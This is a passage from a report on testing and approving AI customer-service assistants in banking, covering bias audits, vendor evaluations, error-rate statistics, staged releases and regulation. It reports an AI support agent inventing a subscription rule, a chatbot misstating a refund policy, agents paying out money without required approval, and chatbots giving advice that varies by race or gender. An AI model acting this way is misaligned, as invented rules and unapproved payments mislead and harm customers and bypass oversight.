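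Even where benchmarks exist, few models may have scores on them. Hudson finds particularly thin evidence for compliance and finance, and recommends treating those scores as a weak signal. The weighting makes this worse, because a specialised compliance test gets little weight if only a few companies report it, however relevant it is to a bank. Missing scores also don't count against a model, so a company can improve its model's position by leaving out bad results.

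The 38 rankings also overlap, because each benchmark counts towards almost four work activities on average. More than 300 of the 452 benchmarks count towards "Processing Information" and more than 300 towards "Making Decisions and Solving Problems", so at least 150 count towards both. The scores for two banking areas can therefore be based on many of the same results, and a good score in one area may mostly reflect general ability.

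Hudson tested whether the choice of weights matters by comparing rankings under four weighting formulas, one of which gave every benchmark the same weight. The rankings had correlations above 0.90 with one another, so they are stable and the elaborate weights change little. This doesn't show that the rankings are right, because none of the paper's four checks compares them with results on a bank's own tasks.

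Hudson intends the scores for making a shortlist and expects the bank to build its own test before choosing. The bank can also use that test to check the shortlist, by including two or three models that the system ranked low and calculating the correlation between the public ranking and its own. If a low-ranked model does well, the bank should widen its next shortlist.

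## Audits of public chatbots and records of live systems

A bank's own test contains only the questions its testers thought of. Outsiders can ask public chatbots other questions, and firms can study what their assistants have told real customers. This evidence is closer to real use than a laboratory test, but the results are often harder to explain.

### Seven chatbots and three money questions

Researchers at the University of Georgia and the University of Rome Tor Vergata asked seven public chatbots for financial advice. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports that they asked how much a family of four with an income of $100,000 should keep for emergencies, what share of their savings a retired couple should withdraw each year, and how a cautious 30-year-old should invest $300,000. They then changed only the race or gender of the person in the prompt. They used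 the free versions and sent every prompt during one week in August 2025 (Quartz, 2026), so the results are a poor guide to current models.

The recommended emergency fund ranged from $19,500 to $37,500, or about 2.3 to 4.5 months of the family's income before tax. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended more for women and African Americans than for white men. Claude recommended $37,500 each time.

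The investment advice varied even more. Gemini told the user to consult a professional, and the other six chatbots recommended putting between 15% and 40% of the money in stocks. DeepSeek recommended putting 75% in bonds for a household led by an African American man and 30% for households led by a white man or woman. On $300,000, the difference is $135,000.

The chatbots agreed most about retirement, but accounts differ on how much. Peat, writing for the university, reports that all seven recommended withdrawing 4% a year for everyone. Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some people, and White, in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think*, also reports two at 5%. For a couple with $500,000, the difference between 4% and 5% is $5,000 a year. The chatbots probably agreed mostly because 4% is a well-known rule of thumb. White notes that many advisers now recommend withdrawing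 less, so the chatbots may all be repeating outdated advice.

### Separating bias from ordinary variation

Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) describe their audit method in a conference abstract. They gave each chatbot the same prompts and then changed the race or gender. They don't mention repeated runs in the abstract, and without them the design can't separate bias from ordinary variation.

Suppose a chatbot recommends $20,000 half of the time and $30,000 the other half, regardless of who asks. If a researcher asks once for each of three households, there is a 75% chance that the three answers won't all match, which will look like bias. DeepSeek's bond advice differed so much between households that it deserves a retest, but researchers can't interpret the difference without knowing how much the advice varies for the same household.

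*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), an audit from Bond University in Australia, tested whether models gave the same advice when asked repeatedly. The researchers described 1,000 imaginary clients to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and had each model choose five times for each client between portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. Gemini made the same choice all five times for 91.5% of clients, GPT for 89.2% and Claude for 83.0%. No model moved between the safest and the riskiest portfolio for the same client.

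The models based their choices mainly on the client's tolerance for risk and the length of the investment. Their choices also differed slightly by gender and ethnicity. Claude tended to choose riskier portfolios for women than for otherwise identical men, and Gemini tended to choose safer ones for clients who were not white. For one borderline client, Gemini had an estimated 37% chance of choosing the riskiest portfolio if he was white and a 27% to 29% chance if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian.

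These differences are less certain than they look because the tests for each model treat five answers about the same client as independent evidence, although the answers were usually identical. When the researchers ran Gemini once per client at temperature zero, the ethnic differences were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

The choice of model made a clearer difference. All three models usually chose the same portfolio for only 72.9% of clients. Claude took more risk with money for a child's education than with retirement savings, while the other two took less.

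The clients in this audit had complete, tidy descriptions, but real people choose what to mention. *AI Financial Advice*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, used prompts that a representative sample of people wrote themselves for GPT-5.2. Two-thirds of the difference between the stock holdings recommended to men and women came from differences in what they wrote, and one-third came from gender labels. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers think such differences could reflect either reasonable guesses about people's circumstances or biased patterns in the training data.

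An audit that changes only a label would therefore miss most of this gap. A bank can send the same question about early withdrawal several times from test accounts that differ only in the customer's title. It can also compare the chatbot's answers to real questions from men with its answers to real questions from women.

### When an assistant should say "I don't know"

Suppliers have also published results for assistants in use. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) describe a model they built at Kasisto and Backbase to answer bank customers' questions from retrieved documents. To teach it to refuse when the documents did not contain the answer, they trained it partly on questions with unhelpful documents, for which the correct reply was "I don't know". They tried different shares of such examples and settled on 22%. Above 26%, the model refused too many questions it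 could have answered.

The offline test of the model used 258 questions from three financial institutions. F1 here combines the share of answers that were correct with the share of answerable questions that received an answer.

| Model | Replied "I don't know" | Answer quality (1–10) | Citation quality (0–100) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, before the extra training | 4.3% | 5.70 | 80.2 | 0.964 |
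| FinRAG-12B | 12.0% | 6.21 | 73.1 | 0.936 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 5.72 | 70.8 | 0.900 |

Katerenchuk and colleagues call Gemma's refusal rate unsafe and GPT-4.1's excessive. But the right rate depends on how many of the questions were unanswerable. They do not state that number, and their other results imply two conflicting figures for it.

One version of the model refused 46.5% of the questions, and 39% of those refusals were correct. That is about 47 correct refusals, so at least 18% of the questions must have been unanswerable. Another version refused only one question and had an F1 of 0.972. With that score, it can have given only about 14 wrong answers, so at most about 5% of the questions could have been unanswerable. A rate of 12% would be too low for the first result and too high for the second.

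A model can also refuse the right number of questions but the wrong ones. A near-final version refused about 34 questions, only 56% of them correctly. The other 15 or so refusals would have turned away customers whose answers were in the documents. A bank should ask a supplier both how many unanswerable questions the assistant answered and how many answerable ones it refused.

The lead in answer quality also needs an independent check, because the scores came from JudgeLM, a model judge that the developers had also used to select some of the training data.

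The live results come from one large US credit union. Katerenchuk and colleagues sampled 3,297 customer queries from May to December 2025. An older model had handled 1,044 of them and FinRAG-12B had handled the other 2,253. The share resolved without a human rose from 77.4% with the older model to 84.5% with FinRAG-12B, a difference too large to put down to chance. Satisfaction rose from 59.5% to 62.9%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

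Both models used the same document store and search, which rules out two other explanations for the improvement. But the paper doesn't mention assigning customers to the models at random. If the old model handled most of its queries in the spring and the new one in the autumn, customers may have asked easier questions later in the year. The supplier says more than 40 institutions use the system, so results from a few of the others would help to show whether the new model caused the improvement.

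### An assistant that makes payments

Malaysia's Ryt Bank lets customers pay people by typing a request such as "Transfer RM10 to Mike". In *Banking Done Right*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe the assistant they helped to build. One component blocks unsafe requests, another identifies what the customer wants, and a third prepares the payment or answers the question. The customer must approve a summary before any money moves. At the time of the paper, the assistant had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month.

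The offline test had 2,000 conversations, which a language model drafted and banking experts corrected. Chua and colleagues compared their own model with four from OpenAI and Google on accuracy, speed, cost, risk and language. They published the results only as a chart with every score rescaled from 0 to 1, so readers can't tell how many of the 2,000 cases any model got right.

Chua and colleagues report that the live assistant made things up in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mostly when answering general questions. The bank tolerates up to 2% for such questions and 0.5% for payments and other high-stakes tasks. The overall rate doesn't show that the assistant met these limits. If half of all cases were general questions and nearly all the errors fell there, the error rate for those questions could be close to 3%. The paper also doesn't explain how the errors were found, so the figure may leave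 out mistakes that neither customers nor staff noticed.

The assistant's published instructions create a risk that a bank could test for directly. They forbid it to give information that isn't in the bank's help pages, but also tell it to answer general financial questions from "common financial knowledge". A customer who asks whether she can withdraw her money early could therefore get a general rule instead of her bank's rule.

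The approval step protects customers better against payment errors than against bad advice. A customer who reads the summary can spot a wrong name or amount, but probably not a misstated rule about her account.

### Three service failures

Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong rule of this kind in November 2022. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline's policy, which the chatbot linked to in its reply, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

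In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was right and another wrong. The tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts, but a bank would be unwise to assume that a link to the terms will excuse a wrong answer.

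A tester with the policy open could have caught this error by asking the chatbot whether a traveller could claim after the trip. Asking several times would have been sensible, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it is unclear whether every customer would have received the same answer.

In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, kept getting logged out when they switched computers. One of them emailed support, and an AI assistant signing itself "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule. Some customers cancelled before Michael Truell, one of the founders, apologised and said the company would label AI replies.

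Nobody could have written a test question about the logouts before they began, but testers could have asked about other problems that the company's documents did not explain and checked whether the assistant admitted that it didn't know. They would probably have discovered that it tended to invent rules, though not this particular rule.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice assistant, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank reversed the cuts in August and admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors. Testing the assistant's answers would not have prevented this, because the bank had misjudged from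 its live figures how much work would remain for its staff.

### What service figures leave out

Firms commonly judge a live assistant by call volume and four other figures, but a serious error may not show up in any of them. Suppose the OakNorth customer who opened her account nine days ago asks a live assistant for her money back. It politely tells her to wait until the account matures, although she can still cancel. She believes it and ends the chat.

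| Measure | What it counts | What the bank would record for her |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Conversations that pass to a member of staff | None, so the case may count as resolved |
| Repeat contact | Customers who return with the same problem within a set time | None, because she has accepted the answer |
| Complaints | Formal expressions of dissatisfaction | None, because she doesn't know that the answer was wrong |
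| Satisfaction | Ratings that customers give after the conversation | Possibly a good rating, for a quick and polite reply |

A lower escalation rate is good only if customers still get the help they need. A bank can reduce escalation by improving the assistant's answers or by making the button for reaching a person harder to find. An assistant that correctly passes every hardship case to staff may have a higher rate than one that wrongly refuses them all.

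Counting repeat contacts identifies some of the customers who gave up the first time, but the result depends on what the bank counts as a repeat. A bank that counts only a second chat within seven days will miss a customer who telephones the next morning or visits a branch a month later. It may also count a satisfied customer who returns with a new question about the same account.

Complaints often contain the detail an investigator needs. Moffatt, for example, had kept a screenshot of his conversation. But most customers who receive a wrong answer never complain, and those who do may take months. A fall in complaints could also mean that customers don't know how to complain.

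The main problem with the satisfaction figures is that customers with unresolved queries evidently rated the service less often. Among customers whose queries FinRAG-12B resolved, 66.7% were satisfied, compared with 25.9% of those whose queries it did not resolve. Overall satisfaction was 62.9%, so about 91% of the ratings must have come from resolved queries, which made up only 84.5% of the sample. Weighting the ratings to match the queries would lower satisfaction from 62.9% to about 61% for FinRAG-12B and from 59.5% to about 56% for the older model.

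In the same ratings, a third of the customers who rated a resolved query were not satisfied. Some may have received a correct answer they disliked, and others may have given up. A bank can tell these cases apart by asking a random sample of these customers, a few days later, whether they managed to do what they wanted.

### Whether customers trust bank chatbots

Customers' trust affects all these figures, because people who distrust a chatbot may avoid it or ask for a person straight away. Crosman (2026) reports in *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?* that experts think banks still need to make themselves and their chatbots more credible. Yet White cites surveys showing that more than half of Americans, and more than three in four adults under 30, already use AI for help with financial decisions.

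These findings are compatible. People may not fully trust a chatbot but still use it because it is quick and free, or they may trust a general chatbot more than a bank's.

Customers need to rely on an assistant when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, so more trust is not always better for them. A survey question about trust alone can't show whether they make this distinction. In the FCA's savings experiment, people became more willing to use a chatbot, but their choices did not improve. A better test would show customers a mix of correct and incorrect answers and record which ones they acted on.

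### Turning real requests into tests

Live records are also a good source of test questions because they contain requests that no tester would have invented. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech draws test questions from the records of a model that serves more than 200 internal applications. Most of the requests come from the company's own software rather than from bank customers, but the sampling problem is similar.

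A simple random sample of the requests contained many near-duplicates, because applications often send the same text with only a name or number changed. The researchers grouped such requests and drew from each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 requests supplied ten times as many test questions as a group of 100, instead of a hundred times as many. A bank could use the same rule to keep thousands of balance enquiries from displacing the few questions about financial hardship.

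The developers also used the records to decide what to fix. Mistakes in following instructions or formatting accounted for 37.9% of the failures they analysed, so they made these a priority in further training.

### Missing comparisons and unseen errors

Field evidence includes customers who write unclearly, leave out important facts and lose money when the answer is wrong. But firms rarely know what would have happened to the same customers with a different assistant or a member of staff. The best remedy is to assign customers at random to the old and new versions of the assistant during the same weeks. This requires enough traffic, and Tsymboi and colleagues found that many of their applications were too short-lived for a reliable comparison. A bank would have the same difficulty with rare but serious requests, such as those from customers facing insolvency.

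Firms also choose what to publish. A supplier can report on a credit union where its model did well and leave out one where it did badly, and a bank has little reason to publicise a failure that no customer has noticed. News reports have the opposite bias, because a journalist is more likely to report one absurd answer than a thousand correct ones. Neither source can show how often bank assistants go wrong.

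To find errors that customers have missed, reviewers have to check conversations that appeared to go well against the account terms and the customer's records. Even if they check 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 800 serious errors a month for an assistant that handles 80,000 requests in that time.

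## How the evidence is turned into a decision

A bank should decide what scores are good enough before it sees its assistant's test results, because people who have worked on a project for months can find reasons to accept almost any score. Flanagan, Das and colleagues (2025), writing from inside the US bank BNY in *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs*, warn that experts may mark answers too generously, knowingly or not, to speed up approval. They recommend blind marking and changing reviewers regularly.

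### Evidence about the whole system

Payzun and colleagues argue that a bank should never approve a system on benchmark scores alone. They want five kinds of evidence, and the table gives an example of each for the fixed-term account assistant.

| Heading | What the bank might ask |
|---|---|
| Data | Does the document store contain the current account terms and no old ones? |
| Model design | Does the assistant look up the terms or answer from general knowledge? |
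| Performance | How often are its answers wrong, and how serious are the errors? |
| Model use and governance | Who is responsible for the assistant, and who can switch it off? |
| IT architecture and implementation | What happens to customers when the model's supplier has an outage? |

Consistency and agreement with human judgement both come under performance, so excellent results on both leave the other four headings to be assessed. The evidence should lead to approval, conditional approval or rejection.

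Payzun and colleagues work for Prometeia, which validates such systems for financial institutions, so they have a commercial interest in thorough validation. They also argue from experience and report no experiment, so nobody knows whether banks that use the five headings make better decisions. But other evidence supports their main point. Princeton had to withdraw a set of airline results because of a fault in the software around the model, which testing the model alone would have missed.

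### Four kinds of answer

The bank should define what good and bad answers look like before choosing measures. Payzun and colleagues suggest categories that fit the fixed-term question well.

| Kind of answer | Example for an OakNorth customer who asks to withdraw early |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | "Not normally, but you can cancel within 14 days of opening the account, and we may make an exception for serious hardship. When did you open it?" |
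| Incomplete | "No, your money has to stay in the account until it matures." |
| Unsafe | "Yes, you'll just lose 90 days' interest." |
| Must escalate | The customer mentions that she is terminally ill, so the assistant should pass her to a member of staff. |

The same reply can belong in different categories for different customers. The flat "no" is incomplete for a customer who is six months into the term and not in hardship, since she couldn't have withdrawn anyway. It is unsafe for a customer who opened her account nine days ago, because she has five days left to cancel and will probably miss the deadline. Reviewers therefore need to see the customer's circumstances as well as the reply.

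Unsafe answers and missed escalations can both cost a customer a lot of money, so the bank can count them together as severe errors.

### Building the test set

The bank needs two sets of test requests. The first is a random sample of real customer requests, taken from call transcripts, emails and chat logs, and it shows how often the assistant would go wrong in service. But if one request in 200 is about hardship, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no hardship requests. The second set therefore consists of rare requests where an error would do serious harm.

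Past complaints are a good source for the second set. The complaint from the Tandem Bank customer who thought closing an account was different from withdrawing money would make an excellent test case.

Sudjianto and colleagues describe a way to find cases that nobody has complained about yet. A program sorts the passages in the bank's documents into topics by meaning and samples from every topic, and a language model writes questions about the sampled passages. Sampling every topic helps cover clauses that customers rarely ask about, such as what happens to a fixed-term account after a bankruptcy. The bank can take more passages from topics where mistakes are expensive. Sudjianto and colleagues also recommend testing the assistant with vague questions, questions outside its job and deliberate attempts to trick it.

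Someone who knows the product should read the generated questions, because Payzun and colleagues warn that synthetic cases can introduce bias. A model that writes questions from the account terms will also tend to reuse their wording, which makes the right passage easier to find than it would be with a real customer's question.

The bank should report the two sets separately. An assistant that fails a tenth of the dangerous cases may still fail very few customers, since those cases are rare. A combined score would depend mostly on how many dangerous cases the testers happened to write.

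### How many tests are enough

If the assistant makes no severe errors in 300 tests, a short calculation shows why its true error rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A bank that uses the customary 95% confidence level can therefore rule out a rate of 1% or more, but not one slightly below it. For n tests without a failure, the formula is

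highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

At 100,000 conversations a month, a 1% rate of severe errors means 1,000 a month. The bank would need about 3,000 tests without a severe error to show that there are fewer than 100 a month, and about 30,000 to show fewer than ten. Few banks could have people check that many answers. A bank that can't accept the number of severe errors that the tests leave possible has to limit how many customers the assistant serves or what it can do.

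A bank that insists on a perfect record may also reject a good assistant. The table compares three rules that each exclude a rate above 1%.

| Severe errors allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

With the shortest test, the bank would wrongly reject this assistant about a quarter of the time. The bank has to choose its rule before testing starts. If it plans 299 tests, sees an error and keeps adding tests until the result looks acceptable, a bad assistant gets several chances to pass.

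These calculations assume that the marker notices every severe error. The model judge that Stoianov and colleagues used to find unsupported statements caught 74% of the answers that reviewers had marked as wrong. If a bank relied on a judge like that, 300 tests without a flag would be compatible with an error rate of about 1.3%.

### Why repeated runs don't count as separate tests

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. A bank could reach 300 tests by asking 30 questions ten times each, but that would be much weaker evidence than asking 300 different questions.

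Suppose the assistant always fails on 5% of the questions that customers ask and always succeeds on the rest. If the bank picks 30 questions at random and asks each one ten times, there is a 21% chance that its sample includes none of the questions the assistant fails. The bank will then get 300 successes out of 300, and asking each question a hundred times would only produce more successes. With 300 different questions, the chance of missing all the ones the assistant fails is less than one in a million.

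Most assistants are less predictable than this, so repeats usually add some information. A standard approximation is

effective number of tests = number of runs ÷ (1 + (runs per question − 1) × r)

where r measures how similar the results of repeated runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If r is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent tests, and the highest plausible failure rate is 5.3% instead of 1%. If r is 1, they are worth 30 tests and the rate could be 9.5%. A bank that has seen no failures can't estimate r from its own results, because every run came out the same. The safest course is to count each question once.

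Different questions can also be related. If the search can't find OakNorth's clause about the 14-day window, the assistant may fail every question that depends on it. Fifty questions about that clause mostly test whether the search can find it, so they provide little evidence of how well the assistant handles the rest of the terms.

The bank still needs to repeat tests to measure consistency, but it shouldn't count the repeats as additional tests when it estimates severe errors.

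### What an average can hide

Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 test requests, of which 980 are routine and 20 involve hardship.

| | Routine requests correct | Hardship requests correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant C | 970 of 980 | 8 of 20 | 97.8% |
| Assistant D | 955 of 980 | 20 of 20 | 97.5% |

C has the better average but fails 12 of the 20 customers who most need help. If D's extra mistakes on routine requests are only incomplete answers, D is clearly the better choice. Payzun and colleagues therefore want reports to give results for each category and describe the worst failures.

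Flanagan and colleagues propose two measures that would separate C from D. The critical error rate counts only serious mistakes, and escalation recall is the share of cases the assistant hands over, out of those that need a person. The bank also has to count unnecessary escalations, because an assistant that hands over every customer has perfect recall.

### A decision about the fixed-term assistant

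The bank can now set a limit for each property. The limits and results below are invented, and another bank could reasonably choose different limits.

| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors on 628 random requests | At most 2 | 2 |
| Questions that get the same decision in all eight wordings | At least 90 of 100 | 93 |
| Answers that experts accept | At least 90% | 94% |
| Hardship cases handed to staff | At least 58 of 60 | 51 |
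| Correct cancellations within the 14-day window | At least 299 of 299 | 40 of 40 so far |

The assistant missed nine of the 60 hardship cases, though an average of these results would look good. It handled all 40 cancellations correctly, but that only rules out a failure rate above about 7%.

The bank can approve the assistant for some tasks and restrict it on others. It could let the assistant explain the account terms to customers directly, and let it prepare a cancellation for a member of staff to approve. The bank can't trust the assistant to recognise which customers in hardship need a person, so it could add a separate filter that sends any message about illness, debt or lost income to staff, then test the new arrangement on hardship cases that the developers haven't seen.

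The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, supports this way of choosing how much freedom to give an assistant. In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Technical sophistication matters less, since a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

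The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the framework's two kinds of human control in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). With a "human in the loop", a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the system and can step in. The fixed-term bank would use the first for cancellations and the second for explanations of the terms. The bank's software should block each cancellation until a person approves it, since agents in Bank-World sometimes paid out money without the approval their instructions required.

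Human approval takes staff time, and Flanagan and colleagues point out that staff who have to check every output may start to wonder whether the tool saves any work. Still, most US banks seem to accept the extra work for now. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports the OCC's finding that banks generally keep people involved when they use generative AI, the kind that produces text and other content.

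### Releasing the assistant in stages

Even a good set of tests leaves out things that real customers do. Payzun and colleagues recommend two intermediate steps before fully releasing a system that can do serious harm.

In the first, called shadow mode, staff go on answering customers while the assistant writes its own replies to the same messages. Customers never see these replies, so a mistake harms nobody. Reviewers compare the two sets of replies and investigate the differences, which are sometimes due to a mistake by staff. But shadow mode mostly tests first replies. If the assistant's reply asks a customer when she opened her account, she never sees the question, so reviewers can't find out what she would have answered or what the assistant would have done next.

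The second step is a limited release, often called a canary release, in which only a small share of customers use the assistant. If the bank handles 100,000 conversations a month and sends 2% of them to the assistant, a severe error rate of 1% would affect about 20 conversations a month, compared with 1,000 in a full release. Choosing these customers at random also gives the bank a fair comparison with the old service.

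The bank should decide in advance which findings would make it pause the release. Suppose reviewers read 300 random conversations a month and two or more severe errors trigger a pause. An assistant with a true severe-error rate of 1% would trigger a pause in the first month about 80% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% would do so about 4% of the time. A single case of a rarer and more harmful mistake, such as closing the wrong account, should be enough for a pause.

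Reviews during the limited release also strengthen the earlier evidence. If reviewers found no errors in 300 random requests before the release and find none in another 300 during it, the highest plausible error rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The two samples can be combined only if the bank hasn't changed the assistant in between and customers are still asking the same sorts of questions.

Monitoring has to continue after the full release. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A random sample tracks the average well, but it will usually miss an error that affects one customer in 10,000. To find such errors, the bank can read every conversation that mentions hardship, every cancellation and every complaint.

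When something goes wrong, investigators need to be able to reconstruct what happened. Payzun and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the model and data, the passages the search retrieved, and any tools the assistant used. Without those records, the bank may know that a customer received the wrong notice period but not whether the model or an old document caused the error.

### Retesting after a change

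Approval applies to the system the bank tested. Payzun and colleagues want new tests after a change to the model, instructions, search method, tools or filters, or an update to the document index.

A change to the documents can be harder to handle than a new model. Suppose OakNorth extended its cancellation period from 14 to 30 days. The answer key for many test questions would be wrong, so an assistant that still gave the old rule would pass. The old terms might stay in the document store beside the new ones, and some customers who opened their accounts before the change might still have only 14 days. The bank would have to correct the answer key first, then test the assistant on questions from customers who opened accounts before the change and from those who opened them after.

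After any change, the bank can first rerun its old test questions to see whether anything that used to work has broken. But to estimate the error rate again, it needs a new random sample of requests, because the developers have been fixing the assistant's mistakes on the old questions.

If results get worse, the bank can find the cause by changing one part at a time. Payzun and colleagues suggest rerunning the same tasks with search turned off, with fixed documents or with a different version of the model. If the assistant answers correctly when it receives the right passage, the bank should repair the search instead of buying another model.

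Running a short set of questions every night can help the bank detect changes a supplier hasn't announced, as long as the bank compares the answers with the assistant's normal variation.

### How Lloyds checks its answers

Computer Weekly's *GenAI in banking* reports that Lloyds Banking Group has tested FinLLM, a language model specialised in finance, in a chatbot that finds information in internal documentation for the group's own auditors. Starting with auditors limits the harm from mistakes, because they are trained to check evidence and no customer depends directly on the reply.

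Lloyds also uses a method that its chief data and analytics officer, Ranil Boteju, calls "agent as a judge". One model produces a result, and several others score it independently. The scores help the bank check whether the result follows the FCA's guidelines and the bank's own rules. Lloyds developed the method with Aveni, the company behind FinLLM, and Boteju says the controls are still being refined.

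Computer Weekly gives no error rates, acceptance limits or figures for agreement between the judges and human experts. The judges could also miss the same errors. The example is therefore good evidence that a large bank considers such checks worthwhile, but not that they catch enough errors.

### What US regulators expect

In April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced the guidance on model risk that US banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends validating a model before its first use, monitoring it afterwards and putting more work into the more important models. It also calls for "effective challenge", critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made.

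The guidance doesn't formally apply to a chatbot built on a language model. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions) because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems through their own risk management. It isn't binding even for the models it covers, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

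The exclusion has left banks with little guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI themselves. The regulators had said in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap in November with the framework for examiners. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, but it covers ordinary uses such as customer service and fraud detection. It suggests what examiners might look at under 16 headings, including testing, monitoring and human control. As Morrison Foerster notes, it sets no enforceable standards, but it shows banks what examiners may ask about.

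Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk levels for examiners.

Federal guidance sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum error rate for a bank's chatbot. Consumer protection and other laws still apply, and a bank can't excuse a breach by saying that a model wrote the message.

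### What the EU and the UK require

The EU AI Act is binding, and its bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amendment of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The current dates come from *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), updated in October 2026.

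| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Annex III includes systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy. An assistant that only explains the terms of a savings account probably falls outside it, but could become high-risk if the bank later used it to help decide on loans. A bank should check the classification again whenever it gives the assistant a new job. Even if the assistant is not high-risk, the Act requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

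Companies that provide high-risk systems will have to monitor them after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that they must keep a monitoring plan, and that the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. Technical standards are also late, and by October 2026 only one of those for high-risk systems, the standard on quality management, had appeared.

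In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty is more relevant to the fixed-term question. Since July 2023 it has applied to products on sale, and it covers chatbots in the same way as letters or web pages. A firm's communications must meet customers' information needs, be likely to be understood, and equip customers to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, the firm must test communications before using them and monitor their effects afterwards.

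The requirement about decisions means that a comprehension test isn't enough. In the FCA's savings experiment, most people understood the written guidance, but about half still chose the wrong account. A bank could test its assistant similarly by giving customers a situation and the assistant's answer, then asking what they would do. If a customer on day nine can repeat the answer word for word but decides to wait until the account matures, she has not received the help that the Duty requires.

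Compliance staff can't stand in for customers in such a test, so the Duty also affects the choice of reference group.

### Whether small firms can afford the tests

This is arguably too much work for a small firm. If two experts each spend five minutes on each of 628 answers, marking alone takes about 105 hours, or three working weeks for one person. The firm also has to write the dangerous cases, repeat some of the work after each change and keep reviewing live conversations. Flanagan and colleagues say that designing tests for a bank's validation team is tedious and causes delays, and that experts often have time for only a handful of outputs.

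The usual view is that higher-risk uses need deeper testing. US regulators apply it to traditional models. They expect the April guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC says its guidance doesn't require community banks to validate their models every year. The EU's July amendment also simplifies documentation for small and mid-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

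This reply is only partly convincing. The number of tests needed to establish an error rate hardly depends on the number of customers, so a credit union with 2,000 conversations a month needs about as many tests as a bank with 100,000 and pays about 50 times as much per conversation. A severe error rate of 1% would mean 20 severe errors a month at the credit union and 1,000 at the bank, but each customer would face the same risk. Small size can justify accepting weaker evidence about incomplete answers or clumsy wording, but it hardly justifies doing so for mistakes that could cost someone her savings.

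A small firm can reduce the work of testing further by giving the assistant a narrower job. It can use a general leaderboard to rule out weak models, then let only its staff use the assistant, with the account terms open beside them. It can also replace the assistant's answers to the most dangerous questions with text that an expert has written and checked. The firm still needs to test whether the assistant shows this text to the right customers, but that takes much less work than marking hundreds of free-form replies.

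Firms can also share some of the testing. Flanagan and colleagues want industry benchmarks for common banking tasks so that each bank doesn't have to prove the same abilities again. A supplier that serves dozens of credit unions could run these tests once for all its customers. Each customer would still have to test its own terms, because a supplier's results can't show whether the assistant correctly states that this credit union requires 35 days' notice. In its guidance on traditional models, the Federal Reserve similarly expects a bank to validate those it buys, either itself or through an outside party.

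Suppose the credit union adds 100 questions about its own accounts to the supplier's tests and finds no severe errors. The true rate of severe errors on questions like these could still be about 3%. That may be acceptable when an employee checks each answer against the terms, but it would be far too high for an assistant that closes accounts on its own.
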